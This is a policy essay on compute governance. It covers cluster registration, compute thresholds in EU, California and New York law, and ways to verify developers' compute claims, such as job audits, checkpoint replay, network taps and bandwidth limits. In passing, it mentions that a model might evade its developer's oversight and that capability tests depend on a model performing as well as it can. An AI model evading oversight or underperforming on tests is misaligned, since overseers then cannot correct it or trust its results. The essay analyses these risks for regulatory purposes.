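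Speed is the obvious measure, since it determines how long a training run takes. Scher and colleagues also count memory, requiring registration of any cluster whose chips have more total memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s would have to be registered. The memory rule is meant to prevent illicit training spread over several groups of chips. A government interested in inference might also want to count memory, because chips with a lot of it are good at running large models. For a register of frontier training clusters, speed alone is probably enough, and a single figure is easier to check.

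The threshold for registration could also be set in electrical power. In July 2025 the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defined the AI data centres eligible for faster permits as those with more than 100 megawatts of new load. Power is much easier to verify from outside than speed, but each megawatt supports more computing as chips improve. At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI expects each megawatt to run nearly three times as many H100-equivalents in 2028 as in 2026. A register could require sites above a power threshold to report the number and type of their chips.

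Deciding which machines count as one cluster is a harder problem. The order's temporary definition counted each data centre separately, but the reports about Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 suggest that developers sometimes train one model across several. Suppose a company trains a model on two linked campuses with 60,000 H100s each. In 16-bit arithmetic, each campus is well below 10^20 operations per second, but together they exceed it. Counting by site would record them as two medium-sized clusters instead of one large one.

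Pilz and colleagues expect this to become more common, because a cluster that follows the current trend would need about 9 gigawatts by 2030, which would be hard to supply in one place. They suggest that a company's total capacity may then be a better guide to what it can train than its largest site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly recommends focusing more on chips than on data centres, partly because linked data centres will increasingly be able to work as one.

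The draft rule of 2024 partly dealt with this by requiring only that machines be "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C have no direct link. But the rule specified "data center networking", and a company could reasonably have thought that this didn't include a long-distance cable between two campuses. The broader definition by Scher and colleagues covers machines that share a site, machines with a total connection of more than 25 Gbit/s between them, and any others networked to work on the same task. A regulator can check the speed of a connection before anyone uses it, but needs to know what the machines are working on to apply the last criterion.

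A company total makes these distinctions less important. It also removes most of the benefit of dividing hardware into units that fall below the reporting threshold. But a total alone would overstate the compute a company uses for training. Google's, for example, would include the chips that recommend YouTube videos and those it rents to customers. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Owners should probably report both the total and a list of sites, and say which sites they have linked for training.

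### Who has to report

With an in-house cluster, the owner, operator and user are the same company, or at least belong to the same group. With a leased cluster, it is less clear who must report. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle supplies the chips and OpenAI uses them. Either company could be said to "possess" the cluster, a word the draft rule didn't define. Under a narrow reading, only Oracle would have had to report, and the government might not have learned that OpenAI was using the cluster.

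*Keep the Future Human* (2023) would require the "custodians" of AI hardware to report how much computation their machines had performed, first to their own government and later to an international agency as well. At a further stage, the hardware would send the figures directly to the agency. The word "custodian" describes an operator better than a landlord or a distant investor, but it would still leave out a tenant that runs software on someone else's machines.

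Requiring both the owner and the main user to report, and to name each other, would be simpler. This would produce some duplicate entries, which officials could match by address, but it would also give the regulator two independent accounts of the same cluster. If Oracle reported 400,000 chips and OpenAI reported 300,000, the companies would have to explain the difference. When a company uses its own cluster, no second company files a report, so outside checks on its entry are more important.

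The draft rule covered organisations set up under American law, including their foreign branches. It didn't mention subsidiaries, which, unlike branches, are separate legal companies. Meta might therefore not have had to report a data centre in Ireland that it held through an Irish company. The export rule of November 2026 instead depends on where a company's ultimate parent is based. If a register used the same test, an American group would have to include its clusters abroad, wherever it had incorporated the companies that held them. A foreign group's clusters in the United States should count as well, since the government would presumably want to know about every large cluster on its territory.

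### Reporting plans or purchases

A register of completed clusters would be more accurate and less sensitive than one of planned clusters. Companies dislike disclosing plans, and plans are often wrong. Meta, for example, never confirmed that it had met its chip-buying goal for 2024.

A quarterly report would also often come too late. Suppose a company switched on a cluster of 101,000 H100s on April 16 and did not have to report it until the next quarterly notice, on July 15. In those 90 days, the cluster could complete three training runs of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. The draft rule required six months' notice, which would give officials time to ask questions, and perhaps arrange a visit, before the first run began.

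Scher and colleagues would require anyone moving AI chips to give 14 days' notice and get approval first. That would be excessive for a domestic register, but a short deadline for important changes makes sense. An owner could report firm orders six months ahead, then confirm the details within two weeks of switching the cluster on, selling it or leasing it out. If nothing changed, one confirmation a year would be enough.

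### Secrecy and security

Developers regard the size of their clusters as a commercial secret, particularly for clusters they haven't built yet. The bureau accepted that the information was "extremely sensitive" and intended to keep reports confidential under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits disclosure unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. A ban on disclosure doesn't protect the data from hackers, so *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the technology trade association CCIA, asked the bureau to specify in the rule how it would secure the data.

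This was a fair request, especially as companies were to email their notices to an ordinary government address. A complete list of a country's largest clusters, with locations and expansion plans, would be valuable to foreign spies and potentially to saboteurs. Anyone can already find many of the sites on Epoch AI's map, but not the exact chips or the plans. The government could reduce the risk by collecting less. A register of hardware needs the location, owner, user, chips and connections, but not the information about model weights, test results or security arrangements that the bureau also planned to request. The government could keep that information in a separate system. Secret registers have a precedent in arms control. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

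In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would verify what companies do with their chips and why companies should trust the verifiers. They expect some companies to resist even limited monitoring, but note that large AI developers had signed voluntary safety commitments and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for an international agency. Those statements are weak evidence that companies would accept a binding duty. Five months later, when the bureau asked for comments on a rule, trade groups objected to parts of it. But a cluster register would be less intrusive than the on-chip monitoring software the paper mostly discusses, because it requires no access to the machines.

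### Legal authority

The executive order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President require reports and records from companies, take sworn testimony and inspect premises when necessary to carry out the Act. The Act specifically allows these powers to be used to study whether American industry can support national defence. The bureau argued that military equipment, intelligence systems and cyber defence increasingly depend on AI, so the government needs to know which companies have the models and the hardware to make them.

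This argument is fairly convincing as a reason for a survey, but more strained as a reason for a permanent duty meant partly to find out whether models are dangerous. Robusto reports that some Republicans in Congress called the requirement a flawed application of the law. Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect the reports but didn't change the Act, so a later president could try again as long as the relevant powers were in force. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically.

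A separate law would be safer. Congress could define a cluster, cover subsidiaries, require owners to report for as long as they have the machines, and set penalties large enough to matter to a company spending billions of dollars. It could also give officials a clear right to inspect. The Defense Production Act mentions inspections of premises, but the draft rule did not use them.

### Cost and accuracy

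The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the bureau hadn't justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. But the burden looks small by the bureau's own estimate of 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared those hours equally, each would spend about 333, or roughly two months of one person's time. The estimate includes the questions about models, so a report on hardware alone should take less. A company with a multibillion-dollar cluster probably already knows how many chips are in it. Smaller organisations would have a stronger objection to the burden if a much lower threshold covered them.

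The accuracy of the reports is a more serious concern, because a company that owns its cluster would be reporting on itself. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended a voluntary way for company staff and third parties to submit information. People who install racks, lay cables or manage the power supply could notice that a cluster was missing from the register or was much larger than reported.

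Officials could also compare the register with sales records and satellite images. If Google reported half of Epoch AI's estimate for Omaha, the difference would exceed the estimate's usual error and justify a visit. A false total for the whole company would be harder to detect, because Epoch's range for Google's TPUs is so wide that Google could leave out several very large clusters and still report a total within it. A count of finished chips from the factories would narrow that range considerably, but an owner could still give the correct number of chips and describe a training cluster as one for ranking advertisements.

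## Requiring developers to report training runs and internal use

A false entry in a cluster register matters less if the law also gives developers duties for their models, whether they used their own chips, Oracle's or a cloud company's. The European Union, California and New York have laws of this kind. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

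### Three laws compared

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue condition | None | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year |
| Notice of a model | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will | Public report at release | Public report at release |
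| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Does the government get a compute figure? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | Yes, for large developers | Yes, on similar terms |
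| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's law produces the most information about compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means including an estimate of its training compute. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should make this estimate before the main training run, so a notice can arrive before the run is finished. The developer must also keep technical documentation on the compute, training time and energy used, and hand it over on request.

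Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, order the developer to reduce risks, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company for giving false or incomplete answers to a formal request, up to a maximum of $6 billion for a company with a turnover of $200 billion.

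California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, focuses on how developers manage risk. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and its assessment of catastrophic risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue for penalties. But a developer doesn't have to tell the state that it has started a training run or how many operations it used. The draft federal rule of 2024 would have required advance notice of such runs.

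SB 53 was stricter before its sponsors made concessions to opponents. According to a California Assembly analysis, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. The audits would have been especially useful for in-house clusters, where no supplier can contradict the developer's report.

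The maximum fine is also small compared with the cost of a training run. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s would take about 82 million chip-hours and cost roughly $164 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, so a $1 million fine would add 0.6%. Bad publicity may deter a large company more than the fine does.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's SB 53 closely. The main additions to California's rules are a shorter deadline for incident reports and a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with the office identifying the company and its main owners, so New York will have a list of the developers it regulates, but not of their training runs.

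*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and the choice of which companies to cover as one of the important decisions still ahead. It will be hard to judge a compute threshold from that evidence if developers never have to report their compute.

### Models that never leave the company

A company can train a model on its own machines and then use it only internally, for example to write code or run experiments. No cloud provider or customer would see it. Laws that apply only when a model is released would not cover it, even if it were the most capable model in the world.

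SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

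Suppose Meta trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in its own Ohio data centre and used it for a year solely to help develop its next model. Meta would count as a large frontier developer from the start of the run, because the law covers companies once they begin training a frontier model. California would receive summaries of Meta's risk assessments, but it wouldn't necessarily learn the size of the run, where it took place or how many copies of the model Meta was running.

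The answer is less clear under the EU's law. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place those models on the European market. An explanatory recital exempts a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Meta could argue that its model qualifies, but the Commission could answer that a model is essential to a European product if it writes much of that product's training data. Pistillo, in legal research cited by Ansari, concludes that the Act applies to internally deployed AI systems, with narrow exceptions. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how the duties apply when a company runs such a model.

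California may go further. In November 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations for independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If these were adopted, the state could also order an emergency shutdown of a model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Testing during training would be the largest change for an in-house developer, because an outsider would know about the model long before its release.

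### The federal framework

The US government no longer has a general rule that requires developers to report training compute. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, focuses on what models can do. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies then had to design a framework under which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before release.

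The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that two months later it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

Conner argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached the same conclusion in June. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios'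 *AI+ Government* called the approach a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

The argument convincingly describes the two releases. A company that has seen the government force a competitor's model off the market will probably treat a request for access as compulsory. But licensing releases gives the government little information about a model that the company keeps for itself, and a developer may have used a model internally for months before the 30 days begin.

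As far as the public record shows, neither the order's test nor the two interventions required a developer to state its training compute, though officials may have asked informally. Testing a finished model doesn't show how many operations were used to train it, so the government could know a model's hacking abilities in detail without knowing whether the developer used 5 × 10^25 operations or 5 × 10^26.

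### Adding up a training run

The laws that do use compute rely on developers to count their own operations, and an in-house run generates no outside bills to check the total against.

Even an honest developer has to decide what to include. The usual estimate starts from the number of weights a model uses to process each token, which is a word or part of one. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights:

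operations to generate text ≈ 2 × weights × tokens

operations to train ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A hypothetical developer trains a model with 250 billion active weights on 40 trillion tokens, a stage called pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates 12 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to problems, and the developer trains it on all of them. Some of the pre-training text is synthetic data from a larger model with a trillion active weights, which wrote 10 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept half. The developer had also abandoned an earlier attempt a quarter of the way through pre-training.

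| Stage | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 6 × 250 billion × 40 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | (2 + 6) × 250 billion × 12 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data, kept half | 2 × 1 trillion × 5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data, discarded half | 2 × 1 trillion × 5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
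| Abandoned run | One quarter of pre-training | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.19 × 10^26 |

The same finished model is below California's threshold if the developer counts only the compute used to generate the synthetic data it kept, but above it if the developer counts the compute used to generate everything the larger model wrote.

SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. It doesn't mention synthetic data, so on the plainest reading the total is 8.4 × 10^25 operations and the model isn't a frontier model under the law. The EU's recitals include synthetic data generation. That doesn't change the model's status in the EU in this example, because pre-training alone is six times the EU threshold. It could matter a great deal for a small model trained mostly on the output of a much larger one.

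Abandoned runs and experiments are harder to classify. A failed run may have taught the developer how to avoid a mistake, but none of its operations shaped the final weights. If developers had to count all such work, they would find it difficult to give each model a separate total, since one experiment may improve several later models. But excluding it gives them some reason to label early stages of training as research. A reasonable rule would exclude experiments but count any run whose weights or outputs the developer used in the final model.

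The total also depends on how the developer measures compute. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If the developer in the example did this throughout, training would take about eight operations per weight and token instead of six, and pre-training and reinforcement learning alone would come to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. A counter on the chips would include the repeated calculations, but an estimate based on the model's size would not. SB 53 doesn't specify which method to use.

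The Commission's guidelines accept calculations from either the hardware or the model's design, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That tolerance is sensible for a first screening but wide near a threshold. With a reported figure of 8.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.9 × 10^25 to 1.09 × 10^26.

Besides choosing a favourable method, a developer that wanted to hide a run could omit a stage of training or describe one model as two. The Commission can ask for the records behind a total, and a developer that falsifies them risks a fine. California has no comparable routine check on the count. The simplest improvement would be to require a breakdown like the one in the table, with chip-hours for each stage, so that officials could at least see which operations the developer had left out.

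### Do thresholds still find the most capable models?

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026, by Anthropic's chief science officer, is a rare disclosure of a developer's own figures. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

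*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification on social media that the total includes reinforcement learning and other later training. If California counts the same way, most of the year's Claude models aren't frontier models under SB 53, though Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer because of its largest models. The EU's duties would still apply to models above 10^25 operations.

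Outsiders can get this wrong, and Vladimir Nesov, who estimates AI companies' compute from public information, gives an example in a reply to backslashN. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and a certain amount of hardware time. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov thought it more likely that Anthropic had used 16-bit arithmetic and half as much hardware time. Each change halves the estimate, so together they reduce it to about 7.5 × 10^25, below California's threshold. Outsiders could not choose between those assumptions until the company published something.

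Better use of reinforcement learning helps explain why compute and capability can diverge. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A threshold that counted only pre-training would miss much of this improvement. Kaplan also warns that such a threshold could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

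Developers can also stay under a training compute threshold by using more compute after training. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if a model answers once, but perhaps 10^24 if it can reason for longer or try many times. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, describe three other ways to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of earlier models, and expanding a trained model into a larger one. A rule that counts the compute used to train the earlier models can cover some of these methods, but it can't cover extra compute at inference because that isn't part of training.

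Defenders of thresholds usually claim only that a threshold can identify the companies at the frontier, even if it doesn't measure danger precisely. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argued that, even as better algorithms eroded a fixed threshold, the most capable models would still come from a few companies with very large amounts of compute, as long as using more of it kept producing better models. The paper also recommended reviewing thresholds regularly, and noted that only three or four models appeared to exceed 10^25 in early 2024.

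That defence still holds for a filter used to decide which models deserve a closer look, but it is much weaker for a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that algorithmic improvements in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If that happened every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. California's threshold would by then have to fall almost to the EU's level to catch the same capability.

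Lowering the threshold would cover more companies. At the same assumed price, 10^25 operations on H100s would cost about $16 million, which many start-ups can afford. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports an objection from the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25, would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley. This objection is reasonable if every developer above the threshold has to prepare expensive safety reports, but much weaker if developers only have to send the government a compute estimate.

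### Revenue, capabilities and research spending

A second condition can exempt small companies. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of affiliated companies. This covers Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose other businesses bring in far more. It would miss a company that had raised several billion dollars from investors, bought its own chips and sold nothing. Such a company might also be the most likely to use its best model only internally.

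The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot measure, was meant to cover more kinds of company. Its size criteria included a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, $500 million a year in AI research spending, and training runs above 10^26 operations. A company would also have had to control a model above a capability threshold. A new state commission would have set that threshold, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

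Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does. A small model that is very good at hacking should worry them more than a large one that isn't. But a regulator can test a model only after learning it exists, and in-house developers can keep early versions secret. The results also depend on how hard the testers try and whether the model performs as well as it can. A compute threshold can apply before training starts, so it makes sense to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need.

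Another option is to look at a company's total research compute instead of a single model. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though individual training runs have become more efficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of progress in AI software:

progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

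With the same amount of work by people and AI, doubling research compute makes progress about 37% faster. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for the extra compute Anthropic would have bought to test more ideas. The exponents in this calculation are assumptions, but the reasoning supports rules that cover experiments as well as final training runs.

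For in-house clusters, a company total would be easier to report because the developer wouldn't have to divide shared experiments among models. It would also be easier to check, because an analyst could compare it with the number of chips the company owns. For example, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have performed at most about 1.9 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, however many models the company trained.

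Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* voluntarily reports some figures on how the company divides its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company record all its chip-hours in a database, with the user, model and purpose of each job, and publish the totals by type of work. In their illustration, research to make models more capable takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They warn that their basic method wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would have reasons to misclassify their work.

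## Checking what a cluster is used for

Dean and Larsen's database would list every job on a company's chips, but the company itself would fill it in. Official compute figures have the same weakness. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on numbers from developers and had no independent technical way to check them.

Researchers have proposed several ways to test a company's account of its own cluster, mostly for treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues) both address governments that are determined to cheat. A regulator dealing with a company in its own country has an easier task, because it can demand documents, punish lies and usually trust the chip manufacturer. The table starts with the method that changes the company's equipment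 least.

| Method | What the company discloses or installs | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditing job records | A log of every job and its chip-hours | How much chip time is unexplained | Possible now |
| Re-running samples | Code, data and saved weights, inside a sealed machine | Whether declared work happened as described | Small experiments |
| Recording network traffic | Taps on the cables | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Designs |
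| Limiting bandwidth | Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups can't train one large model together | Calculations, using existing technology |
| Attesting hardware | New firmware or new chips | What ran on each chip | Partial versions exist; the rest is years away |

### Adding up the chip-hours

To audit job records, the auditor multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period, subtracts the chip-hours in the company's log, and asks the company to account for the rest. The company has to disclose which chips each job used, when the job ran and what it was for. The auditor should get the number of chips from the manufacturer or a registry, and check that no chip is listed in two jobs at the same time.

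Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and can account for 90% of a year's chip-hours. The cluster had 876 million chip-hours available, so 87.6 million are missing. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about 50% utilisation, and an auditor looking for the worst case should assume at least that. In 16-bit arithmetic, the missing time could contain a run of:

87.6 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

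A company could therefore account for 90% of its chip time and still have secretly trained a model above California's threshold.

| H100s | Period | Largest run in the missing 10% | Share the company must account for to rule out 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 90 days | 3.8 × 10^25 | 74% |
| 100,000 | One year | 1.6 × 10^26 | 94% |
| 4 million (roughly Google's operating fleet at the end of 2025) | One year | 6.2 × 10^27 | 99.8% |

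Quarterly audits are less reliable than they seem, because a hidden run could continue from one quarter into the next. For a fleet like Google's, total chip-hours are almost useless as evidence, since broken chips and gaps between jobs could easily account for more than 0.2% of the time. The auditor would do better to look for chip use that resembles a training run. At 50% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or 26,000 H100s for 90 days. An unexplained block of linked chips that size is much more suspicious than the same number of chip-hours scattered across the fleet.

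A company could also hide a run by exaggerating the time its declared work took. If it completed a run of 10^26 operations at 50% utilisation but claimed 35%, it would log 80 million chip-hours instead of 56 million. The extra 24 million would be enough for a secret run of 4.3 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues suggest crediting each job only with the chip-hours an efficient developer would have needed. An honest but inefficient company would then have unexplained hours, so the auditor would need to allow for them or help the company become more efficient.

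Power measurements can test a claim that chips were idle. Kimpson's detector learns the declared work and flags everything else. When the recordings it learned from left out idle chips, its alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, which is an easy mistake to notice. But when Kimpson used idle recordings only to set the alarm level, the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on the declared work. A test with known training exposed this fault, because the detector flagged only 0.17% of that training.

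An in-house cluster is easier to audit in one way, since a single operator holds all the records. At Abilene, an auditor might have to combine logs from Oracle, Microsoft and OpenAI, while one legal demand to Google could cover every campus involved in a training run. But there is no outside provider with its own records, so the auditor has to check the operator's records against evidence from chip deliveries, electricity meters and staff.

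Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that companies could set up suitable job registries within a year. A regulator could start with these registries but would still need a way to check that the jobs listed in them were real.

### Re-running part of the work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the check that many later schemes build on. The check adapts "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues developed in 2021 to let a developer prove it had trained a particular model.

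During training, the company keeps a transcript containing its data in order, its settings and regular copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. It gives the regulator a hash of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Later, the regulator picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. The company loads them into a "trusted cluster", a small machine that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. For each pair, this machine repeats the training from the first checkpoint and reports whether the result matches the second.

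As with registered chips, the regulator can check a random sample instead of repeating the whole run. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations has 10,000 equal segments and 5% are false. Testing 60 segments would give a 95% chance of finding a false one. This would take 6 × 10^23 operations, 0.6% of the original run, or about 18 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. With only 1,000 segments, the same test would take ten times as long. More checkpoints reduce the computation needed for the audit but require more storage. Each can take terabytes, so 10,000 could fill ten petabytes or more.

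Random tests can easily miss a transcript made by joining two training runs, because only the segment at the join is false. With one false segment in 10,000, 60 tests would have a 0.6% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend checking every segment with methods that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

A company trying to stay below a compute threshold might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known program, so that the regulator can reproduce them. A legal version of this rule would need an exception for fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model. The company would then have to identify that model's training transcript, and the regulator could add the two compute totals.

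Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a substantial part of frontier training, is harder to check because the model generates its own training data during the run. The regulator therefore can't guard against fake transcripts by making the company commit to its data beforehand or by randomising the data's order. Even when the company is honest, randomness in the hardware makes repeated runs differ slightly, so the regulator has to accept approximate matches. To check Google's models, the trusted cluster would probably need TPUs, which would have to come from Google.

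Scher and Thiergart put the development time at one to five years. Related work has continued on a smaller scale. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, which lets customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model choose some layers and training steps to check. Hashes confirm that nobody has altered the stored records, and secure hardware then repeats the chosen calculations and compares the results with the recorded outputs. An in-house run has no customer, so the regulator would have to choose what to check.

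Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a trusted cluster, because anyone could check them without seeing the model. But *OVIG* (2026) says they still take too much computation and are too hard to deploy for routine training of large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says replaying checkpoints takes much less computation, though it gives only statistical assurance.

Every re-running technique checks only the work that a company declares, so a company could submit a fully accurate transcript of one model's training and not disclose another model.

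### Recording network traffic

Baker and colleagues suggest detecting undeclared work by placing taps on the cluster's network to record a random sample of the data that servers or chips exchange. A trusted machine would then check whether the declared jobs could have produced that data. Recording traffic between individual chips would be the most thorough, but the links between chips are often proprietary and built into the same package as the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware. Taps between servers would be easier to add but would record less.

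*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A gateway would hash everything that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the regulator, while the company kept the original data. Later, the regulator would choose some hashes, and the company would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show which declared job it came from. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

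A company could try to smuggle information past the gateway in the timing of its messages or in unused parts of their headers. The gateway would therefore rewrite the headers and resend each message on its own schedule. Optical splitters would let the company see everything that went to the regulator, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

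The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, but it wouldn't directly detect a secret training run inside. This matters for in-house clusters because a company could train a model and use it for research on the same campus. The gateway would be more useful if the company had to move the weights to another site, or if engineers elsewhere used the model, because either would create traffic the company would have to explain.

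### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

A regulator could make training impractical, rather than try to recognise it, on chips that a company says it uses only to serve customers. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing such chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

The method relies on a large difference in data use. In a common form of training, each group of chips works on different text and then exchanges corrections to the model's weights with the others. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, the corrections amount to about 810 gigabytes per step, and a step takes 6.2 seconds. When the same model answers questions, a group only needs to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 H100s could read about 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits each:

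training: 810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB per second

inference: 40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 KB per second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. Developers can shrink this gap by compressing the corrections and exchanging them less often. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 100-fold reduction from each, which brings the requirement down to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is still about a hundred times too slow for training.

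Inspectors could check the network equipment and install cameras to make sure nobody changed it, without needing to see any code. But at the limit of 125 kilobytes per second, loading the model onto a group would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that occasionally allowed fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to watch how the company used that switch. They might also need to shield each group against radio signals, because a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training. The limit would probably also rule out generating images or video.

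Scher and Thiergart give two estimates of how long this would take to develop, less than one year and less than two years. Their numbers come from calculations. Better distributed training methods could make the limit obsolete.

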